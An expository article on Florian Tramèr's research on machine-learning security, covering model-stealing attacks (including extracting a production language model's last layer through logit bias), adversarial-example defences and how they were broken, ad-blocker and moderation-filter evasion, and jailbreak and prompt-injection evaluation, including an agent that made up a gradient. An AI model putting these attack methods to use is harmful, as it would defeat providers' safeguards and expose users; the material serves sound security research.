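# Florian Tramèr's doctoral research with Dan Boneh at Stanford, and what SPY Lab took from it

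## From EPFL to Stanford: the training, the early papers and the thesis

Florian Tramèr is a computer scientist who studies the security and privacy of machine learning. Since 2022 he has been an assistant professor at ETH Zurich, where he leads the Secure and Private AI Lab (SPY Lab). His doctoral thesis at Stanford University, *Measuring and enhancing the security of machine learning* (Tramèr, 2021), covers two kinds of failure: models misclassify inputs designed to fool them, and they leak their users' sensitive data. He argues that such inputs are less dangerous in many applications than other researchers had suggested but a real danger in at least one, that existing defences assume too weak an attacker, and that protecting privacy can have fewer drawbacks than it used to. The cryptographer Dan Boneh supervised the thesis, and the computer scientists Percy Liang and Gregory Valiant sat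 on the committee.

Tramèr came to the subject from cryptography. According to his curriculum vitae, he studied at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, for a bachelor's degree from 2009 to 2012, with an exchange year at Carnegie Mellon University, and for a master's degree from 2013 to 2015. During the master's he was a research assistant to the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay. Their joint papers are on cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption, and address problems such as "learning with errors", in which the attacker must recover a secret from linear equations that contain small random errors. Jean-Pierre Hubaux, a specialist in privacy, supervised his master's thesis and then employed him until 2016. They published together on privacy in genetic studies and in ride-hailing.

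Tramèr was at Stanford from 2016 to 2021. The ETH Board, the Swiss body that appoints ETH's professors, announced his post in *22 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2021), while he was still finishing his thesis. Before taking up the post, he spent a year at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, as Foresight Institute's short biography, *Florian Tramer*, also records.

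### Attacks and attackers

Most of his work since then uses a few terms from computer security. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For example, a person can still recognize a banner advertisement after faint changes to its pixels, but a classifier labels it as ordinary page content. How much this matters depends on the *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. A threat model for a spam filter might describe a sender who wants one message to get through, has never seen the filter's code, and can rewrite the message but not the filter.

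In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads an open image classifier can use its parameters to compute which pixels to change. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker doesn't have the parameters. For example, a customer of an online service might send it pictures and see only the labels it returns. *Prompt injection* came later, with language models. It means hiding instructions in data that a language model reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. A web page could contain invisible text that tells an AI assistant to forward the user's e-mail to a stranger.

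### FairTest

Tramèr's master's thesis was about fairness in algorithms. A software tool called FairTest grew out of it, according to MLconf's *Florian Tramer*, a speaker's biography from 2016. In *FairTest*, Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) treat discrimination by a program as a bug that developers should look for as routinely as security holes. They define an "association bug" as a strong statistical link between a program's output and membership of a protected group, where the link holds in a meaningful subset of users and no legitimate factor explains it.

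The tool repeatedly divides users into smaller groups, choosing each split to make the link as strong as possible. This catches harm that an average over all users would hide. The team's model for predicting hospital visits from past insurance claims was highly accurate overall, but FairTest showed that its errors fell mostly on elderly people, especially those with certain existing conditions. The tool also found offensive racial labels in an image tagger.

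FairTest is for honest developers, and the team explicitly excluded programs that conceal their unfairness. In Tramèr's next major project, the person sending the inputs is an attacker.

### Stealing a model through its answers

By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the start-up BigML offered to train models on customers' data and let other programs query those models over the web through an application programming interface (API). Some let a model's owner charge other people for each prediction. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that a paying customer could often reconstruct a model from its answers, which is called *model stealing*. Tramèr did this work at EPFL and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2016, just before he moved to Stanford.

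The weakness lay in the confidence scores. Along with a label such as "fraud", the services returned a probability such as 0.7311, to many digits. Take logistic regression, one of the simplest and most common classifiers. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds a constant β, and squeezes the sum into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Anyone can undo the squeezing. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives

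ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

and this is a linear equation in the unknown weights. Suppose a model has two features, and the attacker sends it three queries.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Confidence p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | w₁ + β = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

The solution is β = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5, so the attacker now has a copy of the model. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 independent queries are enough, regardless of how many records it was trained on. The news site Quartz called the theft "a high-school level exercise" in its headline, which is about right for this case. Tramèr had studied a related but much harder problem with Vaudenay, in which random errors make the linear equations difficult to solve.

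Tramèr and colleagues first tried this on logistic regressions they had trained on public data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy agreed with its original on all tested inputs. At Google's prices, each theft would have cost less than ten cents.

For models with several classes, and for small neural networks, the equations are nonlinear, so the team solved them approximately with the same kind of optimisation used to train such models. Copying a network with 2,225 unknown parameters to more than 99.9% agreement took 11,125 queries. Decision trees, which sort an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, give no equations to solve. For these, the team used the confidence score to identify the branch an input had ended up in, then varied one feature at a time until the score changed, which exposed the threshold of each test.

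They then attacked the real services, targeting only models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon, they copied a handwritten-digit recogniser with 64 features and ten classes, which has 10 × 65 = 650 parameters. This took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents, and the copy matched the original on every test input. Copying an income predictor took 1,485 queries and 15 cents, partly because they first had to work out how Amazon converted raw inputs into features, which its documentation left unclear. On BigML, they copied a credit-scoring tree exactly with 1,150 queries in about ten minutes. They reported the results to the affected companies in February 2016.

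Stealing a model deprives its owner of fees and also turns a black-box target into a white-box one. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model by querying it repeatedly. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that this would take about 800,000 queries for a model that covered 40 people. They recovered all 40 faces with 41,216 queries by first copying the model and then attacking the copy on their own machine.

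Returning only the label is a natural defence, but it gives limited protection. A label shows only which side of the model's decision boundary an input falls on, so the attacker has to search for the boundary. This took about 50 times as many queries as solving equations for simple two-class models, and about 100 times as many for multi-class regressions. That is still practical for someone who wants to get past a fraud detector. For neural networks, the team reached about 99% agreement on test data with an average of 108,200 queries, and they doubted that making more queries would leave an attacker any better off than an honest customer. Rounding the scores to four or five decimals did nothing against the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two decimals weakened the attack, but it still did much better than one using only labels. Whether the extra queries needed without scores are enough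 to deter an attacker depends on what the model is worth.

### One layer of a production language model

None of these methods comes close to copying a modern language model, which has billions of parameters and takes text as input. Tramèr returned to the problem in Zurich, with his doctoral student Daniel Paleka and a group mostly from Google DeepMind. Their attack, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), targets only the model's last layer, where the arithmetic is linear.

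A language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies that list by a large matrix W to produce one score for each of the l tokens (words or pieces of words) in the vocabulary, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much bigger than the hidden state. In Meta's LLaMA models, l is 32,000 and h is between 4,096 and 8,192.

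The attacker then collects the full list of scores for many random prompts. Each list has l entries, but the same matrix computes every list from h numbers, so at most h lists can be independent, and the rest are combinations of those. Counting the independent lists therefore reveals h, the width of the model. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a known width of 2,048, the count was 2,047. The same calculation also recovers the matrix itself, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix, because the attacker doesn't learn the coordinate system in which the model stores its hidden state.

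No commercial API returned full lists of scores, but OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's score. Together, these features were enough to recover the scores. The attacker adds a large known bias to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside the token that was already most likely. Subtracting that token's log-probability from each of the other four cancels the unknown normalising term, and subtracting the bias leaves the true difference in scores, so each query yields four scores. Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to try the attack on five models.

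| OpenAI model | Width h | Cost of finding h | Cost of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The team also extracted the matrix for ada and babbage, with an error far below that of a random guess, and afterwards deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities alone would not have been enough, because the team also found attacks that need only the bias setting and the model's output token. The best of these takes 3.7 queries per score instead of a quarter of a query. The label-only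 attacks from 2016 had also shown that hiding scores is not a sufficient defence.

The team saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it, where the arithmetic stops being linear. Stealing one layer of a small model cost a few dollars in 2024, whereas stealing a complete model in 2016 had cost a few cents. The result matters mainly because it proves that an attacker can extract exact parameters from a deployed language model at all, through two settings that looked harmless.

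### The argument of the thesis

Tramèr does not mention model stealing in the abstract of his Stanford thesis. The attacker he describes there wants the model to give a wrong answer, and would copy the model only to help achieve that.

Tramèr argues that the security implications of adversarial examples have been overstated for many applications. For example, a vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can pull it out of the ground, and gains little from computing a sticker that fools only the camera. The abstract gives one application where the attack is realistic, evading online content moderation. There the attacker has something to gain, controls the whole input, and needs the content to look unchanged to people, so crude alterations would not work. Advertisers are in much the same position with ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by sight, which Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues attacked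 in *AdVersarial* (2018).

He is harsher about defences. He argues that existing techniques work only under threat models so limited that the techniques cannot stop a realistic attack. A typical defence of the time protected an image classifier against changes below some fixed size per pixel, but a spammer can make larger changes. In the summary of a 2021 University of Waterloo talk, *Measuring and Enhancing the Security of Machine Learning*, he went further and called many proposed defences ineffective. A limited threat model is arguably a sensible place for research to start, since a model that fails against tiny changes is unlikely to withstand large ones, but that does not justify deploying the resulting defence on a moderation system.

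In the remaining claims, Tramèr presents methods for protecting privacy. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation, usually makes a model less accurate, but he reports that better-designed input features recover a substantial part of the lost accuracy. He also describes a system for running models in the cloud that combines protected hardware with cryptography to keep the user's data from the cloud provider. The description fits Slalom, which he and Boneh presented in 2019.

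He also published a good deal in those years that is outside this argument. With Ari Juels of Cornell Tech, a co-author since FairTest, he designed a scheme for paying people who find bugs in smart contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain. In 2020, he, Boneh and Kenneth Paterson showed that anonymous cryptocurrencies leak information through side channels, such as the time a computer takes to respond.

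Nicholas Carlini, the first author of the 2024 paper, began publishing with Tramèr in May 2019 with a workshop paper on adversarial examples, and has been one of his most frequent co-authors since. Nicolas Papernot was another regular co-author in the Stanford period, working with Tramèr and Boneh on papers about adversarial examples from 2017.

SPY Lab says it designs attacks that probe how a system performs in the worst case, to understand the system and make it safer. The systems are now mostly language models. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Tramèr asks how outsiders could audit powerful AI systems for flaws when their makers work out of public view. He also asks whether engineers can draw security boundaries inside a machine learning system, as they do in other software, so that it has access to some capabilities but not others.

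## Testing defences against adversarial examples

The most direct way to protect a classifier is *adversarial training*, which means making adversarial examples during training and teaching the model to classify them correctly. By 2017 this worked on small data sets. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, strong attacks were too slow to run at every training step, so researchers at Google used a fast, weak one. Their model seemed to hold up well. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, including Boneh, showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that it was much less robust than it seemed, and proposed a partial remedy.

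### Spoiling the attack instead of resisting it

The attacker in this work may change every pixel of an image, but none by more than a small amount ε. The loss L(h(x), y) measures how badly a model h does on an image x whose true label is y. Ideal adversarial training looks for the model

h* = arg min_h E_(x,y) [ max L(h(x′), y) ], where the maximum is over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is the worst change the attacker could make to one image. The outer minimum picks the model that copes best with such changes on average. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers put an attack in its place. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

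x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(h(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. The attack moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which works well if the loss keeps rising roughly linearly.

A model can do well against this attack either because it has become robust or because its loss has taken a shape that makes the gradient useless. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the attacker may move it by 16. If the loss dips slightly just above 100 and then climbs steeply towards 116, the slope at 100 points the wrong way. The attack darkens the pixel to 84 and fails, although 116 would have fooled the model. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI agent maximises its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend. *Gradient masking* is the general term for cases where a defence looks strong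 because the model's gradients mislead the attack used to test it.

They found this in Google's adversarially trained version of Inception v3, a standard image classifier. The attack was a variant of the one-step method that pushes an image towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. It could change each pixel value by at most ε = 16/256 of the pixel range.

| Test | Error, ordinary Inception v3 | Error, adversarially trained |
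|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Direct one-step attack | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One-step examples made on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one-step attack | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The 26.6% overstates the model's robustness, because examples made on a different model did more damage than a white-box attack, which has full knowledge of the target. That should not happen with a robust model, since a white-box attacker can always use the same examples. In the last test, the attacker uses half the allowed perturbation on a step in a random direction, computes the gradient there, and uses the other half to follow it. The random step moves the attacker away from the region around the original image where the gradient is misleading. Two gradient steps without the random start produced only 58.3% error, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the model's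 own gradient.

Their remedy was to make some of the training examples on other models that were already trained and stayed fixed. The model in training cannot weaken these attacks because it has no influence over the models used to make them. They tested a larger classifier, Inception ResNet v2, with 20 attacks transferred from models that had played no part in its training. The worst error fell from 34.5% with ordinary adversarial training to 27.0%, while the error on unaltered images rose only from 19.8% to 20.2%.

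Tramèr's model came first among 70 entries in the first round of a contest at NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. It scored 95.3%, against 89.9% for the runner-up. The team then published the model, and most of the final entries built on it. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3% but dropped to 11.8% against some attacks. The worst case matters most for security, since an attacker can choose the attack. The entry with the best worst case added random changes to Tramèr's model and never fell below 53.6%.

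Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not protect against white-box attacks that take many small steps, under which error rates were about the same as for the earlier model. They considered black-box security a reasonable goal for deployed systems, but it depends on limiting what the attacker knows about the model, and Tramèr's own work on model stealing had shown how much an attacker can learn from a service's answers. The 2017 paper includes a related warning that an attacker who can see confidence scores could estimate the gradient from queries.

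### Resisting several kinds of change

Two of Tramèr's Stanford papers help explain why his thesis calls the usual threat models too limited. Training a model to resist faint noise doesn't guarantee that it will resist a slight rotation or large changes to a few pixels. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one model could resist several kinds of change at once. They used both the limit above, on the largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞), and a limit on the sum of all changes (ℓ₁).

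They began with a toy problem. Each input belongs to a class y, which is +1 or −1. One large feature, x₀, usually equals y. Each of d small features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02. A single small feature is then almost pure noise, but the sum of all of them has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches y about 98% of the time.

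An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.04 can barely change x₀, but can move the sum by 400, from 200 to −200. If the attacker's changes can instead total at most 2, they can flip x₀ by changing only that feature, but can barely change the sum. A classifier therefore resists many tiny changes if it relies on x₀, and a single big change if it relies on the sum.

No classifier can resist both attacks. Suppose x₀ is +1 while the small features lean towards −1. This could be a +1 input whose small features were shifted by one attack, or a −1 input whose x₀ was flipped by the other. The two cases have exactly the same statistics, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier has an average error of at least one half over the two attacks, so none does better than always answering +1.

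The trade-off was less severe on real images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, separate models reached 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 66.2% against ℓ₁ attacks. Without a trade-off, a single model could reach 66.2% against an attacker who picks the more damaging of the two attacks for each image. The best model trained on both reached 61.1%, while the model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks reached 16.4%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a model trained on both ℓ∞ noise and small rotations and shifts reached 83.8%, compared with the 91.4% possible without a trade-off. Its accuracy fell to 62.6% when the attacker blended the two kinds of change in one image, so a model trained against several attacks can still be vulnerable to their combinations.

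Gradient masking also appeared again when models were trained against a strong many-step attack. The MNIST models learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold, which is a good defence if no pixel can change by more than that. An ℓ₁ attacker can push a single pixel past the threshold, but the loss is flat until the pixel crosses it, so the gradient doesn't point towards this change. A model trained on three kinds of noise looked robust to gradient-based attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to 52%.

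### When a model becomes too stable

The usual threat model also assumes that a small enough change never alters what an image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They changed 20 pixels in an image of a 3 so that people read it as a 5, but models trained to ignore changes of that size still classified it as a 3.

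One defence came with a mathematical proof that it would keep the right label on 87% of test images whatever an attacker did, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues generated 100 altered images within that limit and asked 40 people to label digits. The model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, but matched the people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, the model agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's label stays the same, and for many of these images the original label was no longer right.

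Lowering the limit does not fix this, because even models trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these images than an undefended network. A better measure of distance would help, but a measure that always matched human judgement would already solve the classification task, because one could label any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. It is less certain how far the result extends beyond digits. The team chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which models resisted large changes. They expected the same trade-off on other tasks once models became robust enough for it to appear.

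### Thirteen broken defences

By 2020 most researchers who proposed a defence had accepted that they should test it with an *adaptive attack*, one designed to exploit how that particular defence works. Almost none had done so in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether the adaptive attacks researchers used were good enough.

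Tramèr and his colleagues picked 13 defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, where independent reviewers had found the work sound. Each defence also had to illustrate a distinct idea, and where two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, the team took only one. They reported on every defence they had initially selected, without dropping any that proved hard to break, and got around all 13. They wrote to the developers before publishing, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

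One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to mask gradients. After each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs (a tenth of them in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps abruptly, and the gradient describes the loss only up to the nearest jump. The developers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, or 50.0% in combination with adversarial training.

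Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smooths out the staircase and reveals the overall slope. Accuracy fell to 0%, and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained version, so the defence had removed the protection that adversarial training normally gives. The method resembles the random step of 2017. The original evaluation had missed the weakness partly because it relied on 20 to 40 gradient steps and examples transferred from other models.

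Most of the recurring lessons are about keeping the attack simple. Complicated defences often rest on one or two components, which an attacker can target directly. One of the 13 defences ended with the operation log(exp(y)), which mathematically does nothing but made the gradients numerically unstable; removing it broke the defence. The attacker also needs a goal that corresponds to success. One defence was claimed to detect 71.4% of adversarial examples by looking for signs such as unusually high confidence, which standard attacks maximise. The team instead altered images until the model's scores resembled those for an ordinary image of another class and stayed stable under random noise, which reduced detection to zero. Other lessons were to try several search methods, including ones without gradients, and to use a strong attack whenever a defence includes adversarial training.

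The team left open the possibility that some versions of the ideas behind the 13 defences could improve robustness, but a convincing claim would need a strong adaptive test. Their attacks required no new techniques, so they attributed the problem to how researchers had tested the defences.

### Can the testing be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. Five years later, Tramèr's lab and Google DeepMind loosely tested this claim in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which gave language models the code of a published defence and 1,000 images, and asked them to write an attack. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half its normal level.

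The collection has 51 real implementations. The team began with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 distinct defences with public code, but could not get most of these to run within a few hours. They also added 24 tidy reimplementations from a self-study course, so that they could compare course exercises with real research code.

In March 2025 the best agent on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the exercises, with 75%, but broke only 13% on real code. Carlini and colleagues split the job into four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13, and made a many-step attack work on 11. Much of the difficulty was ordinary software work. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because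 the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. The agents also failed at the part of the job the 2020 paper was about. When gradients were misleading, they never found a proper fix, and in one case the agent made up a gradient.

For the conference version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) combined several agents and raised the scores to 37% on real defences and 87% on exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone reached 30% and 79%. These results are well over a year old and probably understate what current agents can do. They don't quite refute the 2020 claim, which was mainly about fixed attack procedures, because an agent that reads the code and designs a new attack for each defence automates the tailoring that Tramèr and colleagues called for.

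### Language models make the target less clear

With images, researchers agree on what counts as a successful attack. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Tramèr and Carlini, argue that with language models there isn't even agreement on that. The paper was later retitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

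Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition. There is also no natural equivalent of the limit on pixel changes, because a model should not give out dangerous instructions whatever the prompt. The attacker may therefore write anything, and in some threat models may also retrain the model. Text is also hard to search with gradients, because words cannot be changed by small amounts. At the time, people still found better attacks by hand than algorithms did, so defenders lacked a strong automatic test.

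Scoring is also a problem, because researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. A defence that used the same judge to filter its own output would automatically get a perfect score. Companies also update their models without notice, so a later team may not be able to repeat an experiment. The attacker's goal is often clearer in prompt injection, where researchers can check, for example, whether an agent sent a forbidden e-mail, but the range of possible attacks is just as open-ended.

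Rando and colleagues respond to the objection that the old pixel problem was always a toy, and that the field looks stuck only because it has moved on to real threats. They accept that showing a real, immediate danger is worthwhile without precise definitions, but for scientific progress they want narrow, formal problems, and they point out that even resistance to small pixel changes remains unsolved after a decade. To the objection that newer models are plainly harder to jailbreak, they reply that this may be true for average attacks, but most models still fail against the worst ones. The 2017 contest illustrates how much these two measures can differ. Rando and colleagues also concede that stacking several safeguards has helped companies protect users, but note that outsiders cannot properly test the resulting systems.

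*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, with Tramèr as last author, then found that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

*Claudini* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about automatic testing. It describes AI agents that develop attack algorithms by themselves. With access to the target model's parameters, their attacks beat more than 30 existing methods on jailbreak and prompt-injection tests, and the paper proposes testing any new defence against such agents as a minimum. This weakens the 2025 argument that good attacks on language models are too hard to search for, although attacks that beat earlier methods may not beat a skilled person's.

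*AutoDojo* (2026) applies the lesson of the 13 defences to AI agents. It extends AgentDojo, a test environment from Tramèr's lab, with an attacker that adapts to each defence. Across ten defences and five models, fixed attacks often made the defences look better than they were. But an automatic attacker can also be weak. In *APEX* (2026), which proposes another defence for agents, the researchers tried AutoDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that it did little better than AgentDojo's original attacks. They left the result out of their adaptive tests because they considered an attack that adds so little pressure a poor test of a defence's robustness.

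## Ad-blockers that look at the page: an attack with a real motive

Most research on defences assumed that the attacker starts with a given image and may alter it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked who such an attacker might be. They distinguished five limits on what an attacker can submit and looked for a realistic case of each.

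| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |
| Anything that delivers certain content | Spam, malware |
| Anything that seems innocent | A television advert that secretly commands a voice assistant |
| A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| A given input, with no change that a person could notice | None found |

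People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping, and a spammer can design an image from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a less visible change can help an attacker, for example by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make an invisible change can still make a visible one. Yet more than fifty papers on defences used rules closest to the last row.

In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr and colleagues replied that visual ad-blocking belongs in that row. An ad network has to show the ad its customer paid for, and can't keep trying new ads until one gets through. The user shouldn't notice anything unusual. The blocker also runs on the user's computer, so anyone can download it and inspect its classifier. Invisibility seems less strict a requirement than the other two conditions, since a publisher could probably accept a slightly grainy page. But publishers have money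 at stake, and no obvious cruder method would leave the ad intact.

### From page code to pixels

Ordinary blockers identify ads by their web addresses and page code, using filter lists that volunteers help to maintain. Publishers respond by changing the code. Facebook kept rewriting the code behind its "Sponsored" caption, and hid fake captions in ordinary posts so that blockers would remove those posts too. Developers hoped it would be harder to evade a blocker that recognised ads by their appearance, because changing how an ad looks would affect users.

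The early versions still depended partly on page code. Ad-Highlighter, a research prototype, compared the image files in a page with the AdChoices logo, a small icon that many networks put on their ads. A site could defeat it by splitting the logo into fragments that the browser shows side by side. To prevent this, a blocker has to examine the page as the browser displays it. Adblock Plus was developing a blocker called Sentinel that searched screenshots of Facebook for ads, and a project called Percival put a classifier inside the browser.

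A blocker of this kind typically divides the page into pieces (such as single images or the frames that ad networks fill), classifies each piece as an ad or not, and hides the ads. Sentinel's neural network instead takes the whole screenshot and outputs rectangles around the ads.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven classifiers and evaded all of them. Three looked for the AdChoices logo among a page's images, three classified single frames (one of these was Percival's), and one took the whole page. The test data came from ten popular news sites and included 59 frames and 20 screenshots, which showed 30 ads in total. To evade the three frame classifiers, the team didn't need to change any pixel by more than 4 brightness levels out of 255.

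The whole-page classifier posed a new problem, because no single attacker controls everything in the screenshot. The publisher can't edit the ads, and the ad network doesn't know what will surround them. The team therefore computed a single pattern δ that works on many pages x at once. Their network proposes 10,647 rectangles per page and keeps those with a confidence above τ = 0.5. To make it miss the ads, the attacker minimises

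Σ_x Σ_b max(conf_b(x ⊙ δ) − (τ − κ), 0)

where x ⊙ δ is the page with the pattern applied, b runs over the rectangles and κ is a safety margin. If κ is 0.1, a rectangle with confidence 0.7 adds 0.3 to the sum, and one with confidence 0.3 adds nothing. The optimisation therefore concentrates on rectangles that are still at or near the point where the blocker would act.

The team used 200 screenshots of other news sites to compute a 20-kilobyte pattern that a publisher can tile over a page. The pattern is 99% transparent and lets clicks through. The blocker detected none of the ads on the 20 test pages when this overlay was in place. Another pattern, placed in a page footer, made the blocker falsely detect an ad on 19 of the 20 pages. If a script finds that the footer has disappeared, the publisher knows that the visitor uses a blocker and can refuse access.

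The test was small, covering twenty pages from ten sites. Sentinel was also unreleased, so the team trained an imitation, which they extended from Facebook to news sites. To keep the test fair, the people who built the imitation did not communicate with the people who attacked it. Even without an attack, the imitation missed 6 of the 30 ads. It also recognised ads mainly by the layout around them, which may not be true of Sentinel. This made it hard to find one pattern that an ad network could add to its ads on every site, so the team made one for BBC pages only. The paper gives that pattern's success rate as 95% in one place and 100% in another. The result for Percival is better evidence about real products, because the team confirmed in Percival's own browser that an altered ad got through.

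A blocker could be retrained on known patterns, but publishers can take their time computing new ones, while the blocker has to decide almost instantly on an ordinary computer. This contest has mostly not happened, because popular blockers still rely mainly on filter lists.

### Hiding another person's post

A blocker can read and change any page its user visits, which no website can do. Tramèr and colleagues showed how a stranger could misuse that power. In their example, Jerry uploads an altered picture to Facebook, and it appears near a post by Tom. The blocker then draws its rectangle around Tom's post and hides it from everyone who uses that blocker, even though Facebook wouldn't let Jerry delete the post himself.

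The attack works because the network uses the entire screenshot to place each rectangle. This makes the network faster and more accurate, but it also lets pixels in one part of the page affect decisions about another. Facebook's software has boundaries between users, but a screenshot doesn't show them.

Ad-Highlighter had a related weakness in how it tested whether a "Sponsored" link was genuine. It simulated a click and checked where the link led. Anyone able to post a link with that label could therefore try to make other people's browsers visit a page the poster chose. The team's attempt on Facebook failed only because Facebook happened to redirect links in a way that Ad-Highlighter couldn't follow.

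### The cost of being caught

Many real attackers don't have the classifier's code. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which draws on a survey of 271 practitioners, found that research often assumes attackers have information they would rarely have in practice. Someone who wants to get a forbidden image past a social network's filter can usually only upload versions of it and see which ones get through.

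Earlier work measured such attacks by their total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this is the wrong measure, because a site may allow a thousand holiday photos but suspend an account after a few forbidden ones. They proposed

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts those the filter flags as bad, and c_flagged is much larger than c₀. In the attacks they examined, at least half of the queries were flagged.

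These attacks repeatedly search for the filter's decision boundary between a harmless image and a forbidden one. Suppose the boundary could be at any of 10,000 positions. A binary search needs about 14 queries, and the filter flags about half of them. An attacker who starts at the harmless end and moves one step at a time may need thousands of queries, but the filter flags only the last one. A compromise is to move in steps of 100 until the first flag and then search the last interval one step at a time, which takes at most about 200 queries and two flags. The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which one can drop an egg without breaking it.

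With such searches, Debenedetti and colleagues cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. They also tested their attack on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. It needed more queries than the original attack (311 instead of 225), but fewer were flagged (79 instead of 172). If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta does, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. These account numbers are estimates, because the detector did not penalise flagged queries.

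Among attacks that limit the overall size of the change rather than the largest change to any pixel, the stealthiest needed at least 350 times as many queries in total, which is probably impractical. The changes that fooled the commercial detector were also noticeable, although the pictures kept their sexual content. The attack therefore belongs in the fourth row of Gilmer's table, with the boxing match. Evading moderation is a realistic threat, but the changes don't have to be invisible.

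### Agents that read other people's text

Like the ad-blocker, an AI agent that handles someone's e-mail acts with its user's privileges while reading material from people who lack them. Prompt injection lets those people misuse the agent, much as Jerry misuses the blocker. The agent can do more damage because it can send messages and move money as well as hide things.

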